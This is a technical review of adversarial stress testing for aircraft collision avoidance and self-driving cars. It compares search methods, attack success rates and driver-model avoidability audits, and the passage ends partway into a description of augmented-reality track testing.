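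The tester searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs each, and found a near miss in 18. Plain random sampling, given the same computing time as the tree search, found none. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, the tester found a near miss in 25. These figures don't show how much more dangerous a third aircraft is, because the starting positions came from a different model and each search had half as many runs. They also don't show how often aircraft nearly collide in service, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict.

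Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its instruction but before the pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In others, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction during the delay. Lee and colleagues considered several of these combinations very rare in practice.

The three-aircraft tests exposed a clearer fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and occasionally all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three aircraft the same vertical speed to follow, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this and were working on it. A single example proves that such a fault exists, and engineers can replay it exactly from its seeds.

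The 82 two-aircraft encounters without a near miss are harder to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a near miss may have been impossible from those starting positions, or the search may have failed to find one. If n runs sampled at random from natural behaviour produce no failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit does not apply to a directed search, because its runs are not a random sample.

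Also, not every failure should be fixed. ACAS X could avoid some sudden vertical manoeuvres by warning pilots earlier, but it would issue more unnecessary warnings. Whether earlier warnings are worthwhile depends on how often pilots make such manoeuvres, which the failure count does not measure.

### Failures that only one system has

Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the method that compares two systems. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. Both encounters receive the same disturbances until the systems' instructions make the encounters diverge. The tester gains points if the system under test fails and loses them if the baseline fails, so it looks for encounters that only the baseline handles safely.

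Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters with each system under test and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. With ACAS X under test, 28 of the 27,000 runs contained a near miss that TCAS avoided, compared with 39 when the roles were reversed. The researchers note that this result agrees with studies using plain random sampling, which also favour ACAS X. In three large sets of simulated encounters, a near miss was 17 to 54 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

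The number of separate encounters is better evidence than the number of runs, because several of the runs kept from one encounter may show nearly the same failure. The 28 near misses came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the search supports the ranking only moderately. The 39 per cent difference in near misses does not estimate the difference in risk, because a longer search could change it without any change to either system.

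### Learning from weaker versions

Adaptive stress testing starts each search from scratch. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues introduced a way to use failures from the system's own training. A system that learns by trial and error fails often at first and rarely at the end. The researchers trained a neural network on data from this training to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. They then ran the finished system in the situations with the highest predicted risk.

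One system controlled a simulated humanoid body that had to stay upright. After 300,000 training runs, it fell only about once in 110,000 runs, far less often than its earlier versions. Another 300,000 runs of the finished system would produce about three falls, too few to teach a network which starting postures are dangerous.

A simple formula shows why failures of a weaker version can help. Suppose the probability of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the system. A version that is 1,000 times weaker then fails 1,000 times as often, which provides 1,000 times as many examples of difficult situations. The network may misjudge how weak the finished system is, but again only the relative sizes of its estimates matter.

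The table gives the average number of runs needed to find one failure, for the median of five trained systems. The driving system failed if the car hit a wall, and its starting situation was the shape of the track.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Situations that caused failures in training | – | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

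Across the five systems, the predictor needed a median of 198 times fewer runs than random testing for driving (range 65 to 250) and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid (range 2,100 to 3,800). Replaying the situations that had caused failures in training, most recent first, was much less effective than the predictor, so the network had learned something about what makes a posture dangerous that also applied to new postures.

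This tester only picks the track or the posture at the start of each run. It could not, for example, wait for a car to start braking and then cut in front of it. The method also assumes that the finished system fails in ways related to its earlier failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If training has removed all the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor will keep directing the tester to situations that the system now handles well.

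### Rewarding collisions and adjusting aggression

The simplest way to train a tester that acts throughout the run is to reward it for collisions. Unlike adaptive stress testing, this does not penalise unnatural behaviour, so the tester may learn whatever manoeuvre causes a crash most reliably. Designers often add other rewards and penalties to prevent this.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, control the balance with a single number. Their tester, ExamPPO, drives one car near the car under test and can slow down, cruise or speed up. Its reward includes

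sin(α) × obstruction + cos(α) × own progress

where α is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The obstruction score rises if the tester's car blocks the tested car's path, brakes hard nearby or makes it slow down. The progress score depends on the speed of the tester's own car. A small α produces a driver concerned with its own journey, while a large one produces a driver that gets in the way. A further penalty applies if the tester's car leaves the road.

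Guo and colleagues tested three driving programs at a junction without traffic lights. One followed rules, one was a neural network, and one was a neural network with a memory of earlier steps. The last three columns give the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Level | Weight on obstruction | Reward for a collision | Rule-based | Network | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | −1 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
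| 2 | 0.45 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.71 | +1 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.89 | +1 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.99 | +1 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The setting clearly affects the difficulty, which jumps between levels 2 and 3. The designers also change the sign of the collision reward between these levels, so part of the jump may come from that change and not from the gradual increase in α. At levels 4 and 5, nearly every run ends in a collision, so the test can no longer distinguish the programs, which requires a level at which some runs fail and others succeed.

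Guo and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that memory makes a driving program more robust. The network with memory had by far the most collisions at the two mildest levels. The rule-based program completed 98, 100 and 72 per cent of journeys at the first three levels, compared with 70, 76 and 66 per cent for the network with memory and 62, 46 and 28 per cent for the plain network. The plain network had no collisions at levels 1 and 2, so counting collisions makes it look safe there, although it often failed to reach its destination.

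The effect of the dial also depends on the road. At level 5, the rule-based program completed none of its journeys at the junction, 34 per cent on a highway and 84 per cent when merging from a ramp. Guo and colleagues list an 80 per cent collision rate for the same highway test, which is hard to reconcile with the 34 per cent completion rate. The completion rate fits their other results better.

Guo and colleagues also compared three testers against the plain network, all at level 3. A tester adapted from a 2024 case study by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella caused collisions in 6 per cent of runs. A version of ExamPPO without its attention mechanism, which helps the network focus on the most relevant features of the other car, caused them in 42 per cent, and the full version in 96 per cent. A developer who had only the first tester might have thought the car was fairly safe. The 96 per cent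 figure is uncertain, because they report 44 per cent for what appears to be the same setting in their comparison of the five levels.

None of these levels corresponds to a known kind of traffic. The reward leaves out the natural probability of the tester's actions, so "level 3" does not indicate how often real drivers behave that way.

### Attacks planned in advance

Another group of methods starts from recorded traffic and changes the path of one or more vehicles to cause a collision. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of scenes in which the tested car crashes. This rate depends heavily on whether the tested car can respond.

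*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) chooses one vehicle in each recorded scene and uses a traffic prediction model to generate 32 paths that vehicle might plausibly take over the next eight seconds. It compares these paths with up to five earlier runs of the tested car through the same scene to estimate how likely each path is to cause a collision. Each path's score is this estimate multiplied by the path's natural probability, which is much like the criticality of a single action, applied to a whole path. Because *CAT* always uses the highest-scoring path instead of sampling among them, the results can't give a failure rate.

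The attacking vehicle follows its chosen path to the end of the run, even if the tested car brakes or swerves. The tester can only adapt between runs, by choosing a new path based on what the car did last time.

The table gives the attack success rate in 100 scenes. In the first column, the tested car follows its recorded path and can't respond, so this test is open-loop. The rule-based driver uses the intelligent driver model, and the learned driver is a neural network. M2I is a traffic prediction model that Zhang and colleagues adapted to plan attacks, and STRIVE is an earlier attack method that gradually adjusts the traffic in each scene.

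| Traffic | Recorded car | Rule-based driver | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, unchanged | 0% | 34% | 14% |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| CAT, one earlier run | 91% | 71% | 62% |
| CAT, five earlier runs | 91% | 86% | 69% |

With five earlier runs instead of one to show how the car responds, CAT's success rate rose from 71 to 86 per cent against the rule-based driver. It stayed the same against the recorded car, which behaves the same way in every run.

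The rule-based driver crashed in 86 per cent of scenes under attack, but it also crashed in 34 per cent of scenes with unchanged traffic, where the replayed vehicles could not react to it. The increase of 52 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the attack's effect than the 86 per cent success rate.

Zhang and colleagues then trained drivers on different kinds of traffic and tested them on new scenes. The table shows how often they crashed.

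| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks planned once, against the recorded car | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Attacks updated as the driver learned | 13.4% | 28.2% |

Updated attacks were more useful than fixed ones, and the benefit extended to scenes without an attacker. This suggests that at least some of the failures revealed weaknesses that also matter in recorded traffic, since training on bizarre crashes alone would be unlikely to improve driving much in ordinary scenes.

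### Attacks that respond to the car

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds knowledge about common types of collision. A language model uses the scene to select a type of collision, a main attacker and up to two supporting vehicles. The supporting vehicles limit the tested car's room to escape but must not hit it. As in CAT, the tester then chooses from a set of plausible paths.

If the car escapes, the tester can retry up to five times. If the car braked early, the next attack leaves it less room to brake. If it steered away, the tester blocks that side more. The tester makes these changes only between runs, so the car never faces an opponent that changes its plan mid-manoeuvre.

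The attack succeeded against a recorded car in 92.6 per cent of scenes. The results below cover 500 scenes with three controllers that could respond. Each success rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

| Controller | Without retries | With up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Cruise | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| Expert | 39.0% | 53.0% |

Letting the car respond therefore roughly halved the success rate, and retries recovered only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing open-loop and closed-loop rates directly, so they compare each controller's results with and without retries. An open-loop rate mainly measures how well the tester can hit a car whose path it already knows, and is weak evidence of how well the driving software avoids collisions.

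Even the closed-loop rates are hard to compare between studies. Wang and colleagues list a 30 per cent success rate for CAT against a learned driver, a figure taken from another paper, while Zhang and colleagues reported 69 per cent against theirs. Both attacks are called CAT, but the drivers and test procedures differ.

Two attacks with nearly the same success rate can also produce very different crashes. Wang and colleagues ran a version of their tester without the language model but with the same number of attacking vehicles. Against the recorded car, it succeeded in 93.0 per cent of scenes, almost the same as the full version. But 43.6 per cent of its samples involved collisions with more than one vehicle, compared with none for the full version. An engineer would find it harder to work out what went wrong in those crashes.

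In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to regenerate the attacker's path at every step, based on what the tested car has just done. They guide the model towards a chosen manoeuvre, such as a cut-in or sudden braking. When they guide it towards a possible collision, they aim for where the tested car will be shortly, because aiming at its current position tended to cause abrupt crashes that left the car little chance to react.

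Pal and colleagues tested two planning programs in 25 scenes with a combined cut-in and braking attack. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 4 per cent for both programs to 23 per cent for one and 26 per cent for the other. In the attacks they examined in detail, both programs relied on braking and never tried to steer around the other car. At junctions, braking alone could not prevent a crash. Knowing how the programs failed is probably more useful to an engineer than the collision rates. The researchers did not run the same attacks with a fixed path, so their results don't show how much replanning at every step adds.

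### Whether rankings survive a change of tester

A developer who compares two versions by counting failures can pick the less safe one. Suppose version A crashes in 5 per cent of cut-ins, which drivers make once in 1,000 chances. Version B crashes half the time after a strange manoeuvre that drivers make once in a million chances. A tester that always chooses the most dangerous manoeuvre will make A crash in 5 per cent of runs and B in 50 per cent, even though A crashes 100 times as often as B in ordinary traffic.

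Some rankings stay the same across tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the learned driver crashed less often than the rule-based one in all five kinds of traffic, by 9 to 22 percentage points. The ranking of ACAS X above TCAS is stronger evidence because it came from both a search for rare failures and random sampling, which work in very different ways. Zhang and colleagues' five tests used the same scenes and simulator, and the vehicles around the tested car always followed fixed paths during a run.

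Smaller differences are less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the expert controller did best without retries, at 39.0 per cent against 44.6 for the cruise controller, but its advantage disappeared with retries. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the network with memory had far more collisions at level 1 than the other two programs, at 30 per cent against 0 and 2 per cent. At level 3 the plain network had the most, though the three programs were close enough for chance to explain the order. A developer could therefore reach different conclusions depending on how aggressive the tester was.

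Pal and colleagues report a more striking reversal. One planner outscored the other without an attacker, 84.65 to 80.49, but scored lower with one, 53.96 to 67.29. These are overall driving scores, and the difference in collisions was only about one scene out of 25. The researchers chose the scenes by hand, which they acknowledge could have introduced bias, and neither planner was consistently better on the standard benchmarks. The result shows that a high ordinary score does not guarantee a high score under attack, but it is weak evidence that one planner is more robust than the other.

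A reversal attributed to an attack sometimes has another cause. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues tested four camera-based driving programs on videos of recorded traffic and on generated videos with an aggressive vehicle. The programs only proposed paths, so this was an open-loop test. The table gives the average share of proposed paths that led to a collision.

| Program | Original video | Original scenes, regenerated | With an aggressive vehicle |
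|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.67% |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.03% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |

DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive swap ranks between the first column and the last, and so do VAD and UniAD. Both swaps had already occurred when the researchers regenerated the original scenes without an aggressive vehicle. The attack made the differences much larger but did not change the order. The two better programs stayed ahead of the two worse ones in all three tests.

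Xu and colleagues also selected the scenes in which one program failed and tested the other three on them. The second program failed in 45 to 85 per cent of these scenes, depending on the pair. This suggests that the programs share some weaknesses, but the figures would have to be compared with each program's failure rate across all the scenes. That rate could also be high, because a scene counts as a failure if even one of its roughly 40 samples leads to a collision.

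The same result shows that a new version can look safer than the old one, even if it is not, when it is tested on the old one's failures. The old version failed in every one of those scenes because the developer chose them for that reason. In Xu and colleagues' test, a different program would have passed 15 to 55 per cent of such scenes without necessarily being any safer. Replaying old failures can confirm that a repair worked in those scenes. To compare the two versions fairly, the developer has to run a new search against each, with the same starting situations and the same number of runs.

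## Audits of whether the failures were realistic and avoidable

An unrestricted tester can cause crashes that no driver could prevent, such as a last-moment swerve into the side of the tested car. A failure count treats these crashes the same as one in which the software ignored a slow cut-in with plenty of room to stop. A developer who wants to act on the count has to sort the failures first, using three separate checks:

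- *Physical possibility*: could a real vehicle move like this?
- *Plausibility*: would a driver in real traffic do this?
- *Avoidability*: could a competent driver in the tested car's place have prevented the crash?

A crash can be realistic but unavoidable, or avoidable but unrealistic. A tired driver who drifts out of lane is behaving plausibly, but a car alongside may have no room to avoid the collision. A driver who stops for no reason on a motorway is behaving strangely, but an attentive driver 200 metres behind can easily stop too. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* that even when a method adds physical limits and traffic rules to an attack, the resulting path may make sense for the attacker but leave the tested car unable to avoid a crash.

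### The careful and competent driver

An avoidability check compares the tested car with a reference driver, usually taken from UN Regulation 157, which was approved in 2021 and covers automated lane-keeping systems. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes it as the first regulation for a system that fully takes over the driving for part of a journey. Where no more specific rule applies, the regulation's text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver could".

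*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains the appeal of this standard. It is hard to prove that a system meets a target accident rate in all the conditions it is built for, but a computer model of a good driver gives a pass or fail in each situation. The regulation provides such models for three motorway events: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. The system must avoid any crash that the model avoids. If the model crashes, the system is expected only to make the crash less severe.

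Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule for auditing simulated crashes in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*:

1. Take a run in which the tested car crashed.
2. Make the attacker repeat exactly the path it took.
3. Let the model driver control the tested car's speed along its original path.
4. If the model driver avoids the crash, attribute the crash to the system under test. Otherwise, don't.

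Their main model driver is the *fuzzy safety model* from the regulation, which rates danger on two scales from 0 to 1. The proactive score depends on whether the car could stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard. The critical score depends on whether the two will soon collide if they carry on as they are. The model then brakes, in metres per second squared, by

4 × proactive score, if the critical score is zero

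4 + 2 × critical score, otherwise

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second when another cuts in at 20. With the regulation's values, the model brakes gently if the gap is less than about 72 metres, and its braking reaches 4 metres per second squared at about 44 metres. Below 7 metres, the critical score rises above zero and braking increases towards the maximum of 6.

The model takes 0.75 seconds to react, and its braking takes about half a second more to build up. In this example, the gap shrinks by 3.75 metres during the reaction, 2.1 metres while the braking builds up and 1.1 metres under full braking, about 7 metres in total. A collision is therefore avoidable if the cut-in leaves 15 metres, but not if it leaves 6.

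Xiao and colleagues repeat the audit with two other models. The *Japanese model*, also from the regulation, does nothing until it identifies a danger, then brakes fully after a reaction time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), an industry proposal, defines the distance a car must keep to stay safe under stated assumptions about what others might do, and brakes when the distance is too short. Unlike the fuzzy model, neither slows gently early on.

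### How CARS chooses and controls its attacker

The crashes in this audit came from CARS, a tester that controls one attacking vehicle at a time. At each 0.1-second step, it rates every nearby vehicle on 13 features, including distance, closing speed, time to collision and whether the gap has been shrinking. A classifier converts these into a probability that the vehicle is the main threat. A vehicle becomes the new attacker only after ranking first for five steps in a row, so a brief spike in another vehicle's probability can't interrupt an attack.

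In validation scenes, the classifier ranked the labelled attacker first 83.0 per cent of the time and in the top three 97.8 per cent of the time. Between 12 and 16 per cent of runs needed a change of attacker. The classifier's rating does not measure the risk of an action, and CARS does not weight crashes by how likely they are to occur naturally, so its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

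A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic plans the attacker's acceleration and turning for the next two seconds. At each step it uses a mixture of eight Gaussians, so it can represent several different manoeuvres. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more dangerous by rewarding it more as it closes in from ahead or behind and from the side, with a bonus for a collision and a small penalty for taking time.

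Xiao and colleagues describe this as optimizing for crashes that are the tested car's fault, but the reward has no term for fault, so the attacker gets the same bonus whether or not a careful driver could have avoided the crash. The comparison with the model drivers comes only afterwards.

### How many of the crashes were avoidable

CARS caused 408 crashes in city scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. The tested car used a diffusion-based planner. The table shows how each model driver performed under the same attacks.

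| Model driver | Crashes avoided | Average smallest distance | Median shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 88.7% | 3.3 m | 2.5 s |
| Japanese model | 79.7% | 0.8 m | 0.7 s |
| RSS | 97.1% | 4.4 m | 2.2 s |

The Japanese model lets the attacker get much closer and avoids the fewest crashes. All three models avoided 73.8 per cent of the crashes, and none of them avoided 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which model the auditor picks. The Japanese model would make a developer look best, while RSS would do the same for someone selling a testing tool.

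The attribution rate also depends on how well the tested car drives. Of the 362 crashes that the fuzzy model avoided, 129 needed only mild braking, 207 needed harder braking and 26 needed something close to an emergency stop. If engineers repaired the planner so that it handled the first two groups, the same attacks would leave 26 avoidable crashes and 46 unavoidable ones, and the attribution rate would fall from 88.7 to 36 per cent. A high rate can therefore mean that the tester is fair or that the tested car drives poorly. Two other planners gave similar rates, 87.8 and 86.0 per cent, but a much better planner might not.

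Xiao and colleagues also used the same attacker, without retraining it, on Chinese highways and at German roundabouts.

| Setting | Fuzzy safety model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

They attribute the low roundabout figures to curved paths and conflicts from the side, which are harder to resolve by braking alone. All three models can only brake here, so their agreement doesn't show how many of the roundabout crashes were unavoidable, since slight steering might have prevented some of them.

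The audit can also make a crash look more avoidable than it was. The CARS attacker reacts to the tested car during the original run but follows a fixed path during the audit. If the model driver brakes early, the attacker continues towards where the car would have been instead of adjusting. The audit therefore shows that a driver could have avoided an attacker on that fixed path, but not necessarily one that could react.

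The speed calculation is also a problem because it subtracts the model driver's braking from the tested car's recorded speed. If the tested car was already braking at 4 metres per second squared and the model adds 6, the total is 10, which exceeds the model's limit of 6. If the tested car was accelerating, the combined braking is less than the model specifies. Xiao and colleagues call 88.7 per cent a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes, because a driver who can steer as well as brake has more ways to avoid a crash. That argument is sound only if the combined braking stays within what the car can do.

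### Other testers under the same audit

Xiao and colleagues applied the same checks to three other attack methods and to a version of CARS whose attacker uses one Gaussian instead of eight. A movement failed the physical check if the attacker's acceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared, its sideways acceleration exceeded 3, or its acceleration changed too abruptly. The crash totals below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

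| Tester | Crashes | Avoidable (fuzzy model) | Steps beyond physical limits | Avoidable crashes with no such step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 36.4% | 3 |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 12.9% | 0 |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 73.1% | 0 |
| CARS, one Gaussian | 62 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 7 |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 0.04% | 352 |

Bezier-CAT ranks first by crash count and STRIVE matches CARS, but only three of Bezier-CAT's and STRIVE's crashes combined pass both checks. The last column is strict because a single step that breaks a limit disqualifies a crash. If up to a tenth of the steps may break a limit, SafeSim keeps 8 of its 13 avoidable crashes, but Bezier-CAT still has none.

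Bezier-CAT is a simple rule-based attack inspired by CAT, so its results should not count against CAT. Bezier-CAT's attackers had an average peak acceleration of 29 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. SafeSim's figure of 44.8 per cent comes from only 29 crashes, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 62 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the figure for CARS.

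The two versions of CARS use the same reward, but with only one Gaussian, the share of crashes that are avoidable falls by almost half and many movements become physically impossible. Much of CARS's advantage therefore comes from its richer model of how traffic moves, which seems to keep the attacks fair even though the reward does not include a term for fairness.

These checks cover physical possibility and avoidability. They leave open how often real drivers behave as the CARS attacker does.

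### Rewarding natural behaviour

Another approach restricts the tester so that it causes fewer useless crashes. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) do this with an extra reward in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*. They first train a neural network to imitate recorded drivers. The tester then earns points for approaching and hitting the tested car, and further points for keeping its action probabilities close to the imitation network's, as measured by KL divergence.

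In 2,000 simulated highway runs, this reward cut collisions with the tested car from 62.8 to 42.2 per cent. It also cut the attacker's collisions with other vehicles from 9.1 to 5.8 per cent of runs. Odd collision types, such as two cars meeting rear to rear, disappeared. The restriction therefore removed about a third of the crashes, at least some of which were of little use.

The restricted attacker still accelerated and braked much harder than ordinary traffic. Its acceleration ranged from −4.9 to 6.3 metres per second squared, compared with −3.1 to 2.1 in normal driving and −6.7 to 10.6 for the unrestricted attacker. It was "natural" only in the sense that it drove more like a human than the unrestricted attacker did.

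Hao and colleagues report a 44 per cent gain in "efficiency", by which they mean a weighted sum of naturalness and aggression scores, not the speed of finding failures. The result depends on the weights. If both scores count equally, the restricted attacker is 43 per cent ahead on highways but 12 per cent behind at junctions.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) restricts the attacker in a similar way. It introduces ADV-0, which generates several possible paths for the attacker from a traffic model and favours those that would lower the tested car's overall driving score. ADV-0 then retrains the path generator on pairs of paths to make the more damaging one more likely, with a penalty for straying from the original traffic model. Because the driving score covers more than crashes, the attacker can also learn to make the car stall or leave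 its route.

The table compares its collision rates with those of a rule-based attacker that has no such restriction.

| Tested driver | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | Unrestricted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver | 16.8% | 40.7% | 69.6% |
| Intelligent driver model | 19.0% | 45.8% | 74.7% |

ADV-0 raises the learned driver's collision rate by 24 percentage points over recorded traffic, and the unrestricted attacker raises it by 53. Staying close to the traffic model therefore removes more than half of the added crashes. This is a real loss only to the extent that the missing crashes were avoidable, which the collision rate doesn't measure.

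### Limiting the attacker's actions

Designers can forbid bad behaviour instead of discouraging it with a reward. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, limit the attacker to a fixed set of positions, speeds and accelerations. In their two-car tests, the attacker must stay within three lanes and may not rear-end the tested car in the same lane.

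Ten times a second, the attacker calculates whether it can get within a chosen distance of the tested car in the next two seconds, whatever that car does. If it can, it follows the plan that guarantees this. Otherwise, it predicts where the tested car will be if its steering and acceleration stay the same, and heads there.

The guarantee holds only if the tested car stays within its assumed limits. In one run, the assumed acceleration limit was 0.67 metres per second squared, but the car accelerated at 2.6 and escaped the attacker. In another run, with a smaller capture distance, the attacker switched to the guaranteed plan after about ten seconds, and the cars collided 2.1 seconds later.

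An attack can be unavoidable even if the attacker obeys traffic rules. Once the guaranteed plan is available, the tested car by definition has no response within its assumed limits that keeps the attacker at a distance. If the car then crashes, its only possible mistake was letting the attacker get into that position. In a third run, a cautious car never let this happen, and the attacker only blocked its way. Capito and colleagues demonstrate the method with individual runs and don't report failure rates, so it remains unknown how many fewer failures the method finds because of their restrictions.

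### Getting close without crashing

*Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill, 2024) goes furthest, because it penalizes the tester for crashes. In its car-following test, the tester's reward rises as the gap to the car behind shrinks, peaks at 25 centimetres and falls to its minimum on contact. The tester therefore learns how aggressively it can drive without causing a crash. A safer following car can tolerate more aggression, so this level of aggression is used to measure the car's safety.

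The study compared two simulated cars that differed only in the minimum distance they tried to keep, 10 or 20 metres. Testers trained against the 20-metre car braked harder, as expected, but almost all the failures disappeared. There were no crashes in 1,200 car-following runs, and the crash rate in cut-ins was between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent.

Crash counts would have ranked the two cars in the wrong order here. The 20-metre car had 11 crashes in 600 cut-in runs and the 10-metre car had 7, though this difference could easily be chance. Tolerated aggression ranked the cars correctly, but Zhu and colleagues knew the right order beforehand and tested only two versions of one simple driving formula. The method would also give very few examples to an engineer who needs crashes to find out what to fix.

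### Training the tester to leave a way out

Mei and colleagues use avoidability to restrict the attacker. For each scene, their generator proposes 32 paths for an attacking vehicle, and a rule-based expert drives the tested car against each one. A path counts as *solvable* if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 per cent of its route. The researchers train the generator to prefer solvable paths.

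After this training, unsolvable cases fell from 606 to 20, and the share of solvable cases rose from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The attacks came about as close to collision as before, with the average shortest time to collision going from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds, and the paths were about as varied. By these measures, the restriction barely weakened the attacks. Mei and colleagues do not give a collision rate for the same comparison, so this result cannot be compared directly with the losses of a third or more under the naturalness rewards.

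The starting figure of 96 per cent is much higher than the 7 per cent for STRIVE, for two reasons. First, the totals match 32 paths in each of 480 scenes, or 15,360 paths, so they appear to include every path the generator proposed, not just the dangerous ones an attacker would pick. Second, the expert can steer and knows in advance where the other vehicles will go. No human driver or self-driving car has that knowledge, so "solvable" is a much weaker condition than "avoidable by a careful driver".

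### Implausible attacks can still reveal real faults

Some engineers would object to discarding failures at all. If a car does not respond to an obstacle it had time to avoid, the software has a fault, even if the obstacle appeared in an unrealistic way. The same fault may cause a crash in an ordinary situation that nobody has tested. A plausibility filter fitted to everyday driving could also remove behaviour that precedes real accidents.

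Training experiments give this argument some support. ADV-0 trained drivers in different kinds of traffic, then tested them in ordinary recorded scenes and in a set of unusually dangerous scenes from real driving logs.

| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic | Near misses in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 89.5% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 20.1% | 74.5% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 83.0% |
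| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 63.5% |

Unrestricted attacks made little difference in ordinary scenes but reduced near misses in dangerous ones by 15 percentage points, so they must have exposed some weaknesses that matter in real traffic. ADV-0 helped more than unrestricted attacks in both tests. CAT, which also takes its attacks from a traffic model, helped more in recorded traffic but less in the dangerous scenes. The methods differ in other ways too, so these results don't settle whether plausible attacks make better training.

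The objection is much weaker for unavoidable crashes. Mei and colleagues point out that a driver in training learns little from situations where every action ends in a crash, and may become overly cautious. Avoidability is therefore a more important filter than realism for an engineer looking for faults. An avoidable crash in strange traffic still gives the engineer something to repair, which is usually not true of an unavoidable crash in normal traffic.

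An estimate of the natural failure rate should include both implausible and unavoidable crashes. Weighting by natural probability already gives implausible crashes little influence, and unavoidable crashes also hurt people.

### What the model driver excuses

An avoidability filter discards every crash that its model driver can't prevent, including those that a better driver could. If the model driver only brakes, the filter discards crashes that the car could have avoided only by steering. The planners that Pal and colleagues attacked never tried to steer away from a collision, so a braking-only audit could have classified some of their crashes as unavoidable and hidden this fault.

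Human reaction times have the same effect. In the earlier cut-in example, the fuzzy model needed a gap of about 7 metres. A computer that reacted in 0.25 seconds instead of 0.75 could manage with 4.5 metres, so the audit may be excusing a fault when a car crashes after a 6-metre cut-in. Whether it should excuse such crashes depends on the audit's purpose. A regulator may be satisfied with a car that matches a careful human, but the car's developer would want to know that it could do better.

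The models may not represent careful humans accurately either. In simulations based on 38 real near-crashes after cut-ins, the regulation's two models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later than they had. An audit with that model could excuse a car for crashes that the human drivers had avoided. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* adds that the regulation assumes particular simplified descriptions of its three motorway events without further examination of that choice. City junctions and roundabouts are even further from the situations the regulation was written for, and pedestrians and cyclists would need different rules altogether.

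Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting where the models disagree instead of choosing one rate. Of their 408 city crashes, all three model drivers avoided about 301 and all three failed to avoid 9. That would leave an engineer 98 disagreements to examine individually.

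## Tests with real vehicles on closed tracks

The crashes in those audits took place in a simulator, which also simulated the tested car's brakes, tyres and steering. A real car might slow down later or follow its planned path less exactly. Engineers can check this on a closed track, but an adversarial tester is meant to cause crashes, and dozens of crashes between real cars would be dangerous and expensive. In *augmented-reality testing*, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives the positions of vehicles that exist only in a simulator.

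### How the loop works

In a 2023 study, Feng and colleagues used this method to test a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source Autoware software. The simulator contained a *digital twin* of the track, a virtual copy with the same lanes and signals.

1. The car measures its position and speed with a high-precision satellite receiver and broadcasts them by radio.
2. Roadside units pass the message to the simulator, which moves the car's virtual copy to the same place.
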